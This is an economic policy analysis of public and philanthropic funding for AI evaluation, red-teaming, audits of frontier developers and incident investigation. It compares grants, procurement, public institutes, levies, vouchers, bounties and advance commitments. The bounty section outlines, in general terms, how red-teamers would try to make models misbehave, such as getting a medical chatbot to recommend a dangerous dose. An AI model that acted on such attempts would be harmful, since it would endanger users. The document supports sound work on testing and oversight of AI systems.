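Nobody has good figures for the size of any market failure in AI evaluation, but an official can still calculate what HM Treasury calls a switching value, the point at which an assumption would reverse the decision. The earlier $5 million evaluation of a model that could cause $5 billion of harm breaks even if it cuts the chance of that harm by 0.1 percentage points. If repairs and delays cost another $20 million, it must cut the chance by 0.5 points. Specialists who can't estimate the true reduction may still be able to judge whether 0.5 points is plausible.

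The official texts are weakest on whether the government could do worse than the market. *OMB’s Problematic Circular A-4 Rewrite*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, urged OMB to "grapple with political failure". The institute is a free-market think tank that opposes most regulation, but the request is reasonable. A minister might be lenient with a national champion, or an agency might favour tests whose results look impressive in a press release. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, supports a large public role but also warns that governments can be slow to build specialist skills. If everyone relied on one public institute, a budget cut could leave nobody to do the work.

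Funding also needs an end date, because evaluators who depend on grants have a reason to keep finding that the market has failed. Thurnherr and colleagues think helping new evaluators with start-up costs could be useful for two to four years, after which governments could concentrate on overseeing them.

### How much testing the money adds

Suppose a government spends $10 million on 50 evaluations at $200,000 each. If developers would have bought 35 of them anyway, the scheme adds 15.

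| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Budget cost per extra evaluation | $10 million ÷ 15 | About $0.67 million |
| Work on the extra evaluations | 15 × $0.2 million | $3 million |
| Waste from raising the taxes | 20% × $10 million | $2 million |
| Cost to society per extra evaluation | $5 million ÷ 15 | About $0.33 million |

The cost to society is half the budget cost because the $7 million for the other 35 evaluations is a transfer from taxpayers to developers, who would otherwise have paid for that work themselves. But raising taxes also has a cost, since people work, save or buy a little less to avoid them. The example assumes that this wastes 20 cents for every dollar raised, including the dollars transferred to developers.

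In general, if an evaluation costs *c*, a share *a* of the funded evaluations is extra, and taxes waste a fraction *t* of what they raise:

Budget cost per extra evaluation = *c* / *a*

Cost to society per extra evaluation = *c* × (1 + *t* / *a*)

By this calculation, a scheme can be worthwhile despite a lot of crowding out. If each extra evaluation brings $500,000 of benefits, only seven of the 50 need to be extra. Seven would bring $3.5 million of benefits at a cost of $3.4 million.

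The budget cost still matters because the government could have spent the $7 million on evaluations that nobody would otherwise buy, or on something else. HM Treasury also asks who gains and who loses, and a gift from taxpayers to some of the world's most valuable companies is hard to defend as fair.

If officials could turn away 25 of the 35 evaluations that developers would have bought anyway, the same 15 extra evaluations would need a budget of only $5 million. Each extra evaluation would then cost the budget $0.33 million and society about $0.27 million. Society would save $1 million in total, so the selection process should cost no more than that.

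All of this depends on the figure of 35, which nobody can observe. Economists estimate such figures by comparing companies that received aid with similar companies that didn't, and there is official guidance on how to do this for research subsidies (Czarnitzki 2023, in *Guidebook for conducting counterfactual impact evaluations of State aid schemes*). The method needs many companies, so it might work for thousands of businesses that buy red-teaming, but we would learn little from it about five frontier developers, each of which is unusual.

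The figure of 15 could also be too high. If evaluators are so scarce that funding these evaluations causes five others to be cancelled, the scheme adds only ten, and the budget cost rises to $1 million per added evaluation. Training more evaluators might then add more testing than paying for tests.

### The evidence on crowding out

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack* argues that federal money has to correct a market failure in "assurance science", which includes research on how models work inside and how to make them resist attack. The advocacy group wants Congress to pass the Reliable AI Research Act and pay for this research. It calls the science a "collective good" and argues that AI companies neglect it because they compete so hard to build more capable models.

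Part of the group's argument isn't about market failure. It blames rivalries between executives and the difficulty of the research, but the research would also be hard for a government. Its argument about a collective good is stronger, because anyone could use a published method for detecting deception in a model. The group also says donors have too little money to fill the gap, but it gives no figures, and philanthropic funding for evaluators has grown quickly.

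The group argues that public money adds to private effort. Its example is the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, which it says increased patents "without crowding out private investment". It doesn't name its evidence there, but the wording is close to that of *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting*, an NBER digest of an economics study published as *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019).

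The study relies on how NIH awards grants. Reviewers score each application, and each NIH institute funds applications in order of rank until its money runs out. Whether an application near the cut-off gets funded is mostly luck. Eight of ten borderline applications might succeed in one research area and only two of ten in another, so the first area gets extra money for reasons that have little to do with its promise. Azoulay and colleagues used data from 1980 to 2012 to compare later patenting by drug and biotechnology companies in luckier and unluckier areas.

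They found that an extra $10 million of NIH money led to 2.7 more company patents in the area. (The digest gives 3.1, from an earlier version.) They also counted patents that didn't cite NIH-funded work, and this wider total would not have risen if public grants had merely replaced private research. A short NBER summary values the 2.7 patents at roughly $14 million to $30 million. In *What Is the Payoff from Public R&D Investments?*, law professor Ouellette (2018) cautions that the true return to society could be higher or lower, but considers the lack of measurable crowding out one of the more precise findings.

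Other research mostly agrees. ITIF, a think tank that favours public research spending, reported in 2020 that each $1 the government spends on research in universities or government laboratories typically leads to about 10 to 30 cents of additional private research spending.

This evidence is good support for the research money that Americans for Responsible Innovation is asking for, but weak support for buying evaluations. NIH mainly funds basic science, which gives companies new ideas to develop, whereas a test of one model is closer to a finished product. Azoulay and colleagues name two ways in which public money can crowd out private effort. It can subsidise research that a company was already doing, which is the danger when a government pays for a developer's evaluation. It can also help competitors enter, so that the company earns less from its own research. A free public benchmark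 could reduce Vals AI's earnings in this way.

The study also measures the net effect on patents, so it can't rule out that some companies cut their research while others expanded theirs by more.

The group's other example, the Human Genome Project, did displace some private research. Celera, a private company, was also sequencing the genome, and NIH scientists pressed ahead partly to put the sequence in the public domain without delay. Crowding out can therefore be worthwhile when the public version is open and the private one would have been secret. This could also apply to a free test for dangerous biological knowledge that replaced a confidential commercial one. But a funder who relies on this argument has to weigh the lost private work against the benefit of openness.

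### A verdict on each service

| | Building tests and methods | Testing frontier models | Red-teaming business products | Auditing frontier developers | Investigating incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which failure? | People who don't pay share the benefits | Outsiders bear the harm; developers choose evaluators | Some buyers can't judge quality | Readers can't judge quality; developers choose auditors | Many could learn from the findings, but nobody buys them |
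| How large? | Unmeasured, probably large for measurement research | Potentially very large | Probably small | Unmeasured | Probably large after a serious incident |
| Would a rule or pooling be cheaper? | Pooling, for part of the work | A rule, for large developers | A rule on disclosure | A rule requiring audits | A rule is necessary for access |
| Would money add activity? | Yes, if the results are open | Mainly where no owner can pay | Very little | Little once a law applies | Yes, once investigators have access |
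| Could government do worse? | It could lock in a poor test | It could bid up scarce salaries | It could attract poor sellers | It could reward box-ticking | It could protect a favoured company |
| When does funding end? | With each project | When a law takes effect | It shouldn't start | When fees can cover inspection | No fixed end, but regular reviews |
| **Verdict** | Fund open work | Fund the exceptions | Don't fund | Help to set up inspection of auditors | Fund a small permanent capacity |
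| **Confidence** | High | Moderate | High | Moderate | Moderate |

Funding for test methods should favour measurement research over benchmarks that companies already sell. We are highly confident in this priority, but not in how much to spend. If nobody outside the project has used a funded method after a few years, the funder should stop funding it.

Testing frontier models may involve the largest market failure of the five, but it doesn't necessarily warrant the most public money, because a law can make large developers pay for it. Public money is warranted for testing models without an owner who can pay, and for dangers so large or secret that the state has to do the testing.

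Even then, taxpayers needn't always bear the cost. PolicyRisk's *OMB Circular A-25* (2026) says US policy is that anyone who gets a special benefit from a federal service should pay its full cost. Charging a developer for a test of its model seems fair even if the test mostly protects the public, because the public needs protection from the developer's own product. Confidence in the verdict is only moderate because it depends on lawmakers. If no government requires outside testing in the next few years, a temporary grant will look better than waiting.

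Red-teaming for businesses already has a working market. Evidence that skilled red-teamers were leaving the market, or that hospitals were going without red-teaming because of its price, would weaken that conclusion.

In auditing, public money makes sense only for setting up a system to inspect auditors. Funding the audits themselves would cover a cost that Illinois has already decided developers should pay.

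Funding for incident investigations should come with legal powers to see logs and interview staff, so that investigators don't need the developer's permission. An end date would make little sense because the need for investigations, like the need for a fire service, is ongoing. A government could instead check every few years whether developers had changed anything because of the findings, and it could recover some of the cost from the companies involved.

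### Doesn't a government need its own experts?

A government that licenses auditors or decides whether a model is too dangerous to release needs people who can tell when a developer is wrong, even if the market for evaluation works perfectly. In the UK, HM Treasury's *Financial Transaction Control Framework* (2025) covers this kind of reason, giving "solving market failures and delivering public services" as two examples of a good reason to intervene.

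A market failure test is the wrong tool for judging spending on AI safety evaluation and red-teaming that the government needs for its own decisions. A defence ministry doesn't have to identify a market failure to justify paying for lawyers. The government should ask what decisions it has to make, what expertise they require, and whether it is cheaper to hire that expertise or contract for it.

But a government needs only enough experts to challenge a developer's report and repeat some of its tests, far fewer than it would need to test every model. It should also consider the expertise that other organizations lose when it recruits. Hiring ten of the best evaluators from nonprofits would improve public capacity but weaken independent capacity.

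### Tests that depend on secrets

An official might argue that markets are irrelevant in national security because private evaluators can't legally see the information they need. Thurnherr and colleagues partly agree. They would have public bodies develop tests of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because developing these tests could require classified information and deep access to the model.

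But they warn against overestimating how often this applies. Much testing for biological risk needs no security clearance. For instance, an evaluator can measure how well a model helps someone troubleshoot ordinary laboratory work, or study how much it helps novices with unclassified tasks. For these tests, and for external red-teaming that checks whether models can be misused for hacking, they recommend public funding for several third parties and possibly a requirement that developers build tests too.

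The need for secrecy limits who can do some of the evaluation work, but it doesn't show how much of that work is necessary or who should pay for it. Secrecy also makes it harder to judge whether government could do worse than the market, because outsiders can't check a secret test. A sensible compromise would be to classify only the parts that need it and let outside evaluators do the rest.

### Creating markets as well as repairing them

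The economist Mariana Mazzucato has argued that governments create and shape markets as well as repair them. If she is right, a market failure test has a built-in bias. An official who demands evidence of a failure will tend to reject the first programme in any new field, because there is no market yet to examine. Illinois is creating demand for audits of frontier developers by law, and weak sales of such audits in 2024 could not have justified that decision.

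The Green Book makes some room for this by recognising "transformational change", in which a group of projects permanently alters how something works and is worth more than the projects would be separately. HM Treasury has also admitted that its guidance needed work, and its *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) promised to help officials assess such changes and to discourage them from relying too heavily on benefit-cost ratios.

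The six questions favour small, measurable repairs, so a government that wants to build a new industry should give more weight to effects that take ten years to appear. It must still answer the questions, because almost any subsidy can be described as creating a market. HM Treasury asks officials who expect a transformation to set out their assumptions openly and support them with evidence. For AI evaluation, a government could say in advance that it expects funded evaluators to earn half of their income from other customers within four years. If they earned only 5%, they would still depend on public money and the programme would not have created a market.

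The argument for using public money to create a market is also weaker where one already exists, as it does for business red-teaming and commercial benchmarks. It is stronger for audits of frontier developers, and stronger still for incident investigation, where there is almost no market.

### How a donor's test differs

A philanthropic funder can apply most of the same tests, but should expect some different results. Because a donor doesn't have to raise taxes, the cost to society in the example of 50 evaluations falls to $200,000 for each extra evaluation. Where donors get tax relief, taxpayers still cover part of that cost. The donor still spends $670,000 for each extra evaluation. Crowding out should worry donors more than governments, because a government can treat the $7 million that developers save as a transfer within the economy, while a donor who gives to prevent disasters has lost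 that money.

Donors can also count benefits that a national government may ignore. The Green Book defines social value as value to UK residents. Suppose an open test for dangerous biological knowledge costs £2 million and brings £1 million of benefit to the UK and £9 million to other countries. A UK official following the Green Book would reject it unless other governments shared the cost, whereas a donor who cares about everyone equally would pay for it.

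A donor can't pass a law, so it has to ask whether a rule is coming and whether its own grant might delay it, rather than whether a rule would be cheaper. Legislators who see donors paying for thorough tests may see less need to make developers pay for them. But a donor can act more quickly than a government and fund work that a government would find awkward, such as an independent check of the government's own tests.

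## Ways to pay and which failure each one fixes

A funder that has found a market failure still has to choose how to pay, and that choice affects what people do to earn the money. For example, a funder awards a research grant for a convincing proposal but pays a bounty for finding a flaw.

The options date back to at least March 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president on technology policy, recommended more federal support for independent auditing and red-teaming. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) suggests help with access to systems, education, research, prizes, datasets, computing power, and hiring into government. An NTIA fact sheet adds bounties. The agency called the order of these efforts "an urgent question for policymakers" but didn't propose one.

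Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation objected that the country should encourage businesses to hire AI developers and engineers, "not divert those resources to hiring more auditors and lawyers", according to ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024). She has a point about scarce talent, but hiring another engineer won't do much for outsiders if the developer has little reason to protect them.

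The US government later bought some outside evaluation. The US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI as an outside tester, and after it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it gave SecureBio a contract for biological evaluations. But in 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation was still asking Congress to pay for assurance research.

The table compares seven ways to pay.

| Instrument | Who pays | What triggers payment | Main failure it corrects | How people could game it |
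|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research grant | Taxpayers, donors or industry | A promising proposal | Benefits spread beyond the buyer | Propose work that is already under way |
| Government purchase | Taxpayers | A finished test or report | Outsiders bear the harm; developers choose evaluators | Do the least that the contract allows |
| Public testing institute | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | An annual budget | Outsiders bear the harm; some tests need secrets | Choose tests that look impressive |
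| Levy | Developers | Revenue, spending or a new model | Each developer waits for the others to pay | Move activity outside the definition |
| Voucher | Taxpayers | A small buyer hires an evaluator | Buyers have no experience of the service | Raise the price to absorb the voucher |
| Bounty | Usually the developer | A confirmed flaw | Developers choose who looks for flaws | Report one flaw in several versions |
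| Advance commitment | Governments or donors | A test that meets a specification | Nobody will buy a new method | Meet the specification without measuring the risk |

### Research grants

Grants suit the development of test methods because the inventor of a method can't charge everyone who benefits from it. The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund has £5 million and gives up to £200,000 per project, according to the UK government. The projects cover problems such as preventing the misuse of AI and protecting critical systems from failure.

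In September 2025 the UK government announced a separate programme, the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, to pay for research, pilots, prototypes and new assurance methods. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) describes the fund's aims but not its results, so it doesn't show whether the fund has produced methods that other evaluators use. The fund focuses on highly capable AI, where the case for grants is good, but also on eight industrial sectors, where some firms already buy assurance. Its managers will have to avoid paying for pilots that a bank or drug company would have bought itself.

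Industry can make grants too. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with several donors, launched the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million. That is a small sum for these companies. Under Koivula and Tlaie's proposed formula, a single large developer could pay about as much every year.

A grant holder gets most of the money before anyone knows whether the method works. A funder could instead pay £150,000 of a £200,000 grant during the project and the other £50,000 once two outside evaluators have managed to run the method. This would catch projects that end with a paper and no usable test, though it wouldn't prove that a usable test measures the right thing. The funder should still pay for well-run studies that find a method doesn't work, since that result saves others from repeating the attempt.

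### Buying evaluations

When a government buys an evaluation, the evaluator works for the government rather than the developer. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, is buying technical help on this basis. Its tender is worth €9.08 million and has six lots, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, or about €1.5 million each on average. Five lots cover particular risks:

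- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control over AI
- harmful manipulation
- "sociotechnical" risks, which come from how people and institutions use AI

For each of the five, contractors will hold workshops to work out how the harm could happen, set thresholds and build evaluation tools. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, leads the group that won the weapons lot. It will also assess frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Technopolis Group, a research consultancy, says the AI Office selected it to work on sociotechnical risks.

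The European Commission will keep the new tools private, according to its tender notice. Secrecy should keep them useful for longer, but it also prevents other evaluators from using them, so the EU is paying mainly for its own ability to enforce the law. It could recover some of the wider benefit by publishing questions once it has replaced them.

The same contractors describe the danger, propose the threshold and build the test. Even in good faith, they may overrate the threats their own tests measure best. The AI Office could ask a different group to review the thresholds, though it might struggle to find one with the right skills.

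Buying is also slow. Bids were due by 25 August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025), and SecureBio (2026) announced its place in FAR.AI's group on 3 February 2026, more than five months later. A government that wants to test a model before release therefore needs to have its contractors in place beforehand.

There may also be very few sellers. SecureBio has sold biological evaluations to both the US government and the EU. A government that hires it gets an experienced evaluator, but one that also works with OpenAI and Anthropic and may depend on them for access and future work. The UK government awarded a contract without competition for a review of the AI Security Institute's risk assessment methods. The notice on Find a Tender, the official procurement site, gives the reason as "absence of competition for technical reasons".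 When there is only one possible supplier, a government can't rely on rival bids to keep the price down.

Woollacott (2026), in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, reports that one of the EU's purchases, a programme led by the consultancy Capgemini, could result in compulsory technical audits before highly capable models go on sale in the EU. Developers could then pay for tests that taxpayers had helped to develop. The AI Office has also held a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators need (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*).

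### Public testing institutes

A government can also employ evaluators directly. The UK AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million. It tests models, makes grants and buys work from outside evaluators such as Apollo Research. An institute can start work on a new model without a tender, and its staff can handle secret information. But its budget doesn't depend on whether its tests are useful. If developers give it access voluntarily, it also has a reason to avoid offending them.

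To decide which work belongs in public hands, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes, eight American and one European. They include aircraft safety, medical software, company accounts, radio devices and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where an industry scored highly on "criticality", which combines four things:

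- how uncertain the risks are
- how badly outsiders could be hurt
- how much it costs to check a company's claims
- how sensitive the information is

They were also more involved in industries with only a few large companies. A public body can't easily inspect every product when there are thousands, as with radio devices.

Stein and colleagues propose that governments choose an auditor by asking first how critical the audit is, then who has or could build the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently. For AI, they want public bodies to take part directly in tests of critical risks that need access to a model's inner workings or to sensitive information, and say outside experts the government appoints could help. Under public oversight, private firms could do most management and security audits, along with standard tests that need only ordinary access to the model.

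They estimated the staff needed by scaling the number of public employees in each regime to an AI industry with $25 billion in annual revenue.

| Regime | Public staff doing this work | Scaled to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | Fewer than 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
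| Securities ratings | 30 | Fewer than 30 |
| Company accounts | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 30 |

Stein and colleagues conclude that a public body in a place the size of the US or EU may need hundreds of auditing staff if AI remains risky and concentrated in a few companies. Their range is very wide, and they call the figures rough first approximations. They extrapolated the largest figure from about 40 people. Scaling by revenue is also questionable, because an AI company can double its sales without releasing any more models.

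They also estimated the work from the bottom up, which makes more sense for AI. If the risks prove critical, they expect each model to need expert red-teaming, tests of what it tends to do, studies of how people use it and studies of its effects on society. Each of these four would take 10 to 100 people working for a month, for a total of 40 to 400 person-months per model. Testing ten models a year would therefore take about 33 to 333 full-time people. This supports "hundreds" only towards the top of the range, and some of those people could work for private evaluators.

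The comparison shows how governments have divided the work, but not whether that division succeeded. It rates the potential harm to outsiders from securities ratings as low, based on an official risk register entry about a technological failure at a major bank. Someone considering the role of credit ratings in the 2008 crisis might rate the harm much higher, and the same method would then favour more public auditing. The study is therefore more useful as a list of things to consider than as a formula.

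### A levy on developers

A levy raises money but doesn't determine how to spend it. Stein and colleagues recommend paying for public institutes and outside auditors with a mix of public budgets and industry fees. Illinois's charge for administering its AI law is a small step toward such funding.

A compulsory levy stops developers from waiting for one another to pay. In the earlier example of five developers and a $6 million test method, a levy of $1.2 million each would leave every developer better off if each gained $2 million from the method. If each gained only $1 million, they would all be slightly worse off, but the levy might still be fair because their models create the risk.

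A flat levy doesn't make a developer more careful, because the developer pays the same whether its models are safe or dangerous. A government could charge more for models that do badly in tests, but that would give developers a stronger reason to influence the tests. It is probably better to keep the levy flat and rely on liability law and fines to encourage care.

Developers will try to reduce whatever the government bases their payments on. A fee per model would encourage them to call a new model an update, and a levy on AI spending would encourage them to describe a data centre as general-purpose. Revenue is easier to check, especially if the rule counts affiliated companies, as the Illinois audit requirement does. But a revenue levy would collect nothing from a new company with a dangerous model and no sales.

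### Vouchers for small buyers

A voucher pays part of the bill when a small organisation hires an evaluator. Suppose a clinic wants its appointment chatbot red-teamed. The usual price is £6,000, and the government gives the clinic a £5,000 voucher, so the clinic pays £1,000. If the tester raises its price to £8,000, the clinic still pays only £3,000 and may not complain. The tester has captured £2,000 of the voucher. Making the clinic pay a percentage of the price would help, because it would then bear part of any increase.

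Vouchers make the most sense for first-time buyers who don't know what red-teaming can do for them. But these buyers are also the least able to recognise a bad tester, so a government would have to limit vouchers to evaluators who had passed some check. It would also need evidence that small organisations are put off by the price rather than unaware of the service.

The case for helping small developers is stronger. Rehse, Valet and Walter suggest in *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models* that legislators could offer start-ups and small businesses cheaper capital or funding reserved for red-teaming. Such support could also suit a university group with a dangerous biology model, as long as the funder chooses the evaluator.

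### Bounties for flaws

Many software companies pay outsiders who report security flaws. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) cites evidence that these programmes consistently find flaws for about the cost of hiring a few more software engineers.

Rehse and colleagues, economists at the German research institute ZEW, described in April 2024 how similar rewards could work in AI red-teaming. They separate four roles. The developer supplies the model and the money. An independent organiser recruits people and gives them access. Red-teamers try to make the model misbehave. Validators confirm each finding and judge how serious it is, because red-teamers would tend to overstate the seriousness of their own findings. The reward rises with the harm a flaw could do and with its novelty, so red-teamers have a reason to look in different places.

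The aim is to measure how hard it is to make the model misbehave in a particular use, since users can type almost anything and nobody can rule out misbehaviour completely. For example, an organiser could report that skilled red-teamers needed 40 hours on average to make a medical chatbot recommend a dangerous dose. A regulator could then decide whether that was hard enough.

Charging the developer also encourages it to test beforehand. If each confirmed flaw costs $10,000 and a model has 200 that the red-teamers would find, the bill is $2 million. Finding and fixing 150 of them first cuts the bill by $1.5 million. However, Rehse and colleagues let the developer commission the organiser, an arrangement they compare to financial auditing, so the developer could choose an organiser whose strict validators reject most claims. A pooled fund could hire the organiser instead and still send the developer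 the bill. The proposal is a policy brief and has not been trialled, so we don't know how well the rewards would work in practice.

Bounties are less suitable for rare, severe risks. A red-teamer who cares only about average earnings will look for a flaw if:

Reward × chance of finding it > cost of looking

The following figures are invented.

| | Common flaw | Rare, severe flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Work needed | 20 hours at $100 | 2,000 hours at $150 |
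| Cost of looking | $2,000 | $300,000 |
| Chance of finding a flaw | 50% | 2% |
| Smallest reward that covers the cost | $4,000 | $15 million |

A funder would pay $300,000 on average for the rare flaw whether it offered the bounty or hired someone to look. But under the bounty, the red-teamer has a 98% chance of working for most of a year and earning nothing. Few virologists could afford that, so the reward would have to be even larger to compensate them for the risk.

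An unclaimed bounty is as hard to interpret as a clean report. The organiser can make it easier to interpret by recording who looked and for how long, which it would have to do anyway to measure difficulty.

A public bounty for getting weapons instructions out of a model could be dangerous, because some of the strangers it attracts might sell the instructions to a criminal or keep them. The validator might also have to make the weapon to confirm that the instructions work. For such risks, it is safer to pay a small group of vetted experts for their time, perhaps with a bonus for serious findings. Bounties work better for prompts that defeat a released model's safeguards, because a validator can usually repeat the attack in minutes.

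### Rewarding auditors for catching companies

Bova and his co-authors use a model, published in the *Journal of Physics: Complexity*, to show why paying auditors only when they catch an unsafe company can destroy the market for good audits. A government might consider such bounties because it would pay nothing to auditors who found nothing, which seems efficient.

The model has 50 AI companies and 50 auditors. Companies race to develop a new capability, and those that skip safety work move faster but may cause a disaster. Each auditor chooses to be rigorous or superficial. In the main example, a rigorous auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and a superficial one never does. A company that gets caught must slow to half the speed of a safe one. Before any government payment, a rigorous auditor loses 1 and a superficial one breaks even.

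Companies see how good their auditor is before they act, and follow one of three strategies. They can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when the auditor is rigorous. The government can't tell the auditors apart. It can offer 1.2 for each unsafe company caught, or pay every auditor 1.2 in advance and take it back if it later finds that the auditor missed something. The auditor's profit is then:

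| What companies do | Pay for catches: rigorous auditor | Pay for catches: superficial auditor | Pay in advance: rigorous auditor | Pay in advance: superficial auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is rigorous | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most. When the government pays for catches, a rigorous auditor deters companies from being unsafe, so it catches no one and loses 1. It then becomes superficial, and the companies go back to being unsafe. A larger reward per catch doesn't help, because a rigorous auditor still catches no one. When the government pays in advance, a rigorous auditor keeps the 1.2 and makes 0.2, while a superficial one has to return the money.

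Bova and his co-authors call the first scheme "Adversarial Incentives" and recommend the second, "Vigilant Incentives". In this example, the advance payment has to exceed 1, the profit an auditor gives up by being rigorous. If the schemes are combined, spending a tenth of the money on rewards for catches does little harm, but spending a fifth makes the market for good audits collapse.

The recommended scheme doesn't make every auditor rigorous. In the paper's simulation, players copy whoever has been doing well and occasionally try something else. If companies come to always act safely, a superficial auditor earns 1.2 and a rigorous one only 0.2 (top row). Auditors then switch to superficial audits, and unsafe companies eventually return.

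Too much caution can also be harmful in the model. If the danger is small and safety work is slow, society may prefer companies to take the risk. In the model, a government that inspects every company prevents more unsafe behaviour than private auditors do, but it also slows down more harmless projects, so the authors favour private auditors when nobody knows how large the risk is. That advantage shrinks as the harm to outsiders grows, because slowing down a harmless project then matters much less than missing a dangerous one. The model is therefore a weaker argument for relying on private auditors where a catastrophe is possible.

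These results come from assumptions rather than data: audits are compulsory, companies know how good their auditor is, companies and auditors don't collude, and the market has 50 AI companies. That is far more than there are frontier developers, and the recommended scheme worked less well with about ten.

The most demanding assumption is that the government can find out what an auditor missed. If a model could help someone make a pathogen but nobody tries for five years, a superficial auditor will keep its payment all that time. Re-checks and planted flaws would provide evidence sooner, and Gujarat's reformed system came close to this scheme. The government would also have to forgive some honest mistakes, because Bova and co-authors warn that auditors may stay out of a market where missing one danger could put them out of business.

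Voluntary bounties mostly avoid this problem because companies offer them to find flaws, and nobody punishes the companies for the results. The authors expect the problem to appear if a regulator starts fining companies based on bounty reports.

### Promising to buy a test that doesn't exist yet

In an advance commitment, funders promise to buy something that meets a specification if anyone produces it. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion this way towards pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Companies had already done much of the science, so the vaccines are better evidence that a commitment can expand production than that it can create a new technology.

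An AI funder could promise $10 million for a test that predicts how much a model would help a beginner with laboratory work. Suppose a team thinks it would spend $3 million developing the test and have a 40% chance of success. The promise is worth $4 million to the team on average, which is more than the development cost, so the team has a reason to try. If every team fails, the funder pays nothing, whereas it would have lost the money if it had given a grant.

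Paying only for success leaves the team with the risk of failure. A nonprofit with 20 staff may not survive a $3 million loss that a large company could absorb. If five teams compete for one payment, each also has a smaller chance of winning. A funder could reduce the risk by giving several teams small grants for early work and saving most of the money for whoever succeeds.

Writing the specification is the hard part. If it names the models that the test has to work on, teams can tune the test to those models. The funder should therefore judge entries on models the teams haven't seen, and compare each test's predictions with the results of a study of beginners doing harmless laboratory tasks. The specification must still be useful in three years, so it shouldn't depend on what today's models find difficult. The funder also has to set the money aside, because teams won't invest if a new minister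 could cancel the promise to pay.

A single payment for publishing a test method would be better than a charge for each use, because a finished method costs almost nothing to reuse. Paying by the dose was reasonable for vaccines because every dose costs something to make. The funder could then pay the team a smaller amount each year to write new secret questions, for as long as independent checks show that the test still works.
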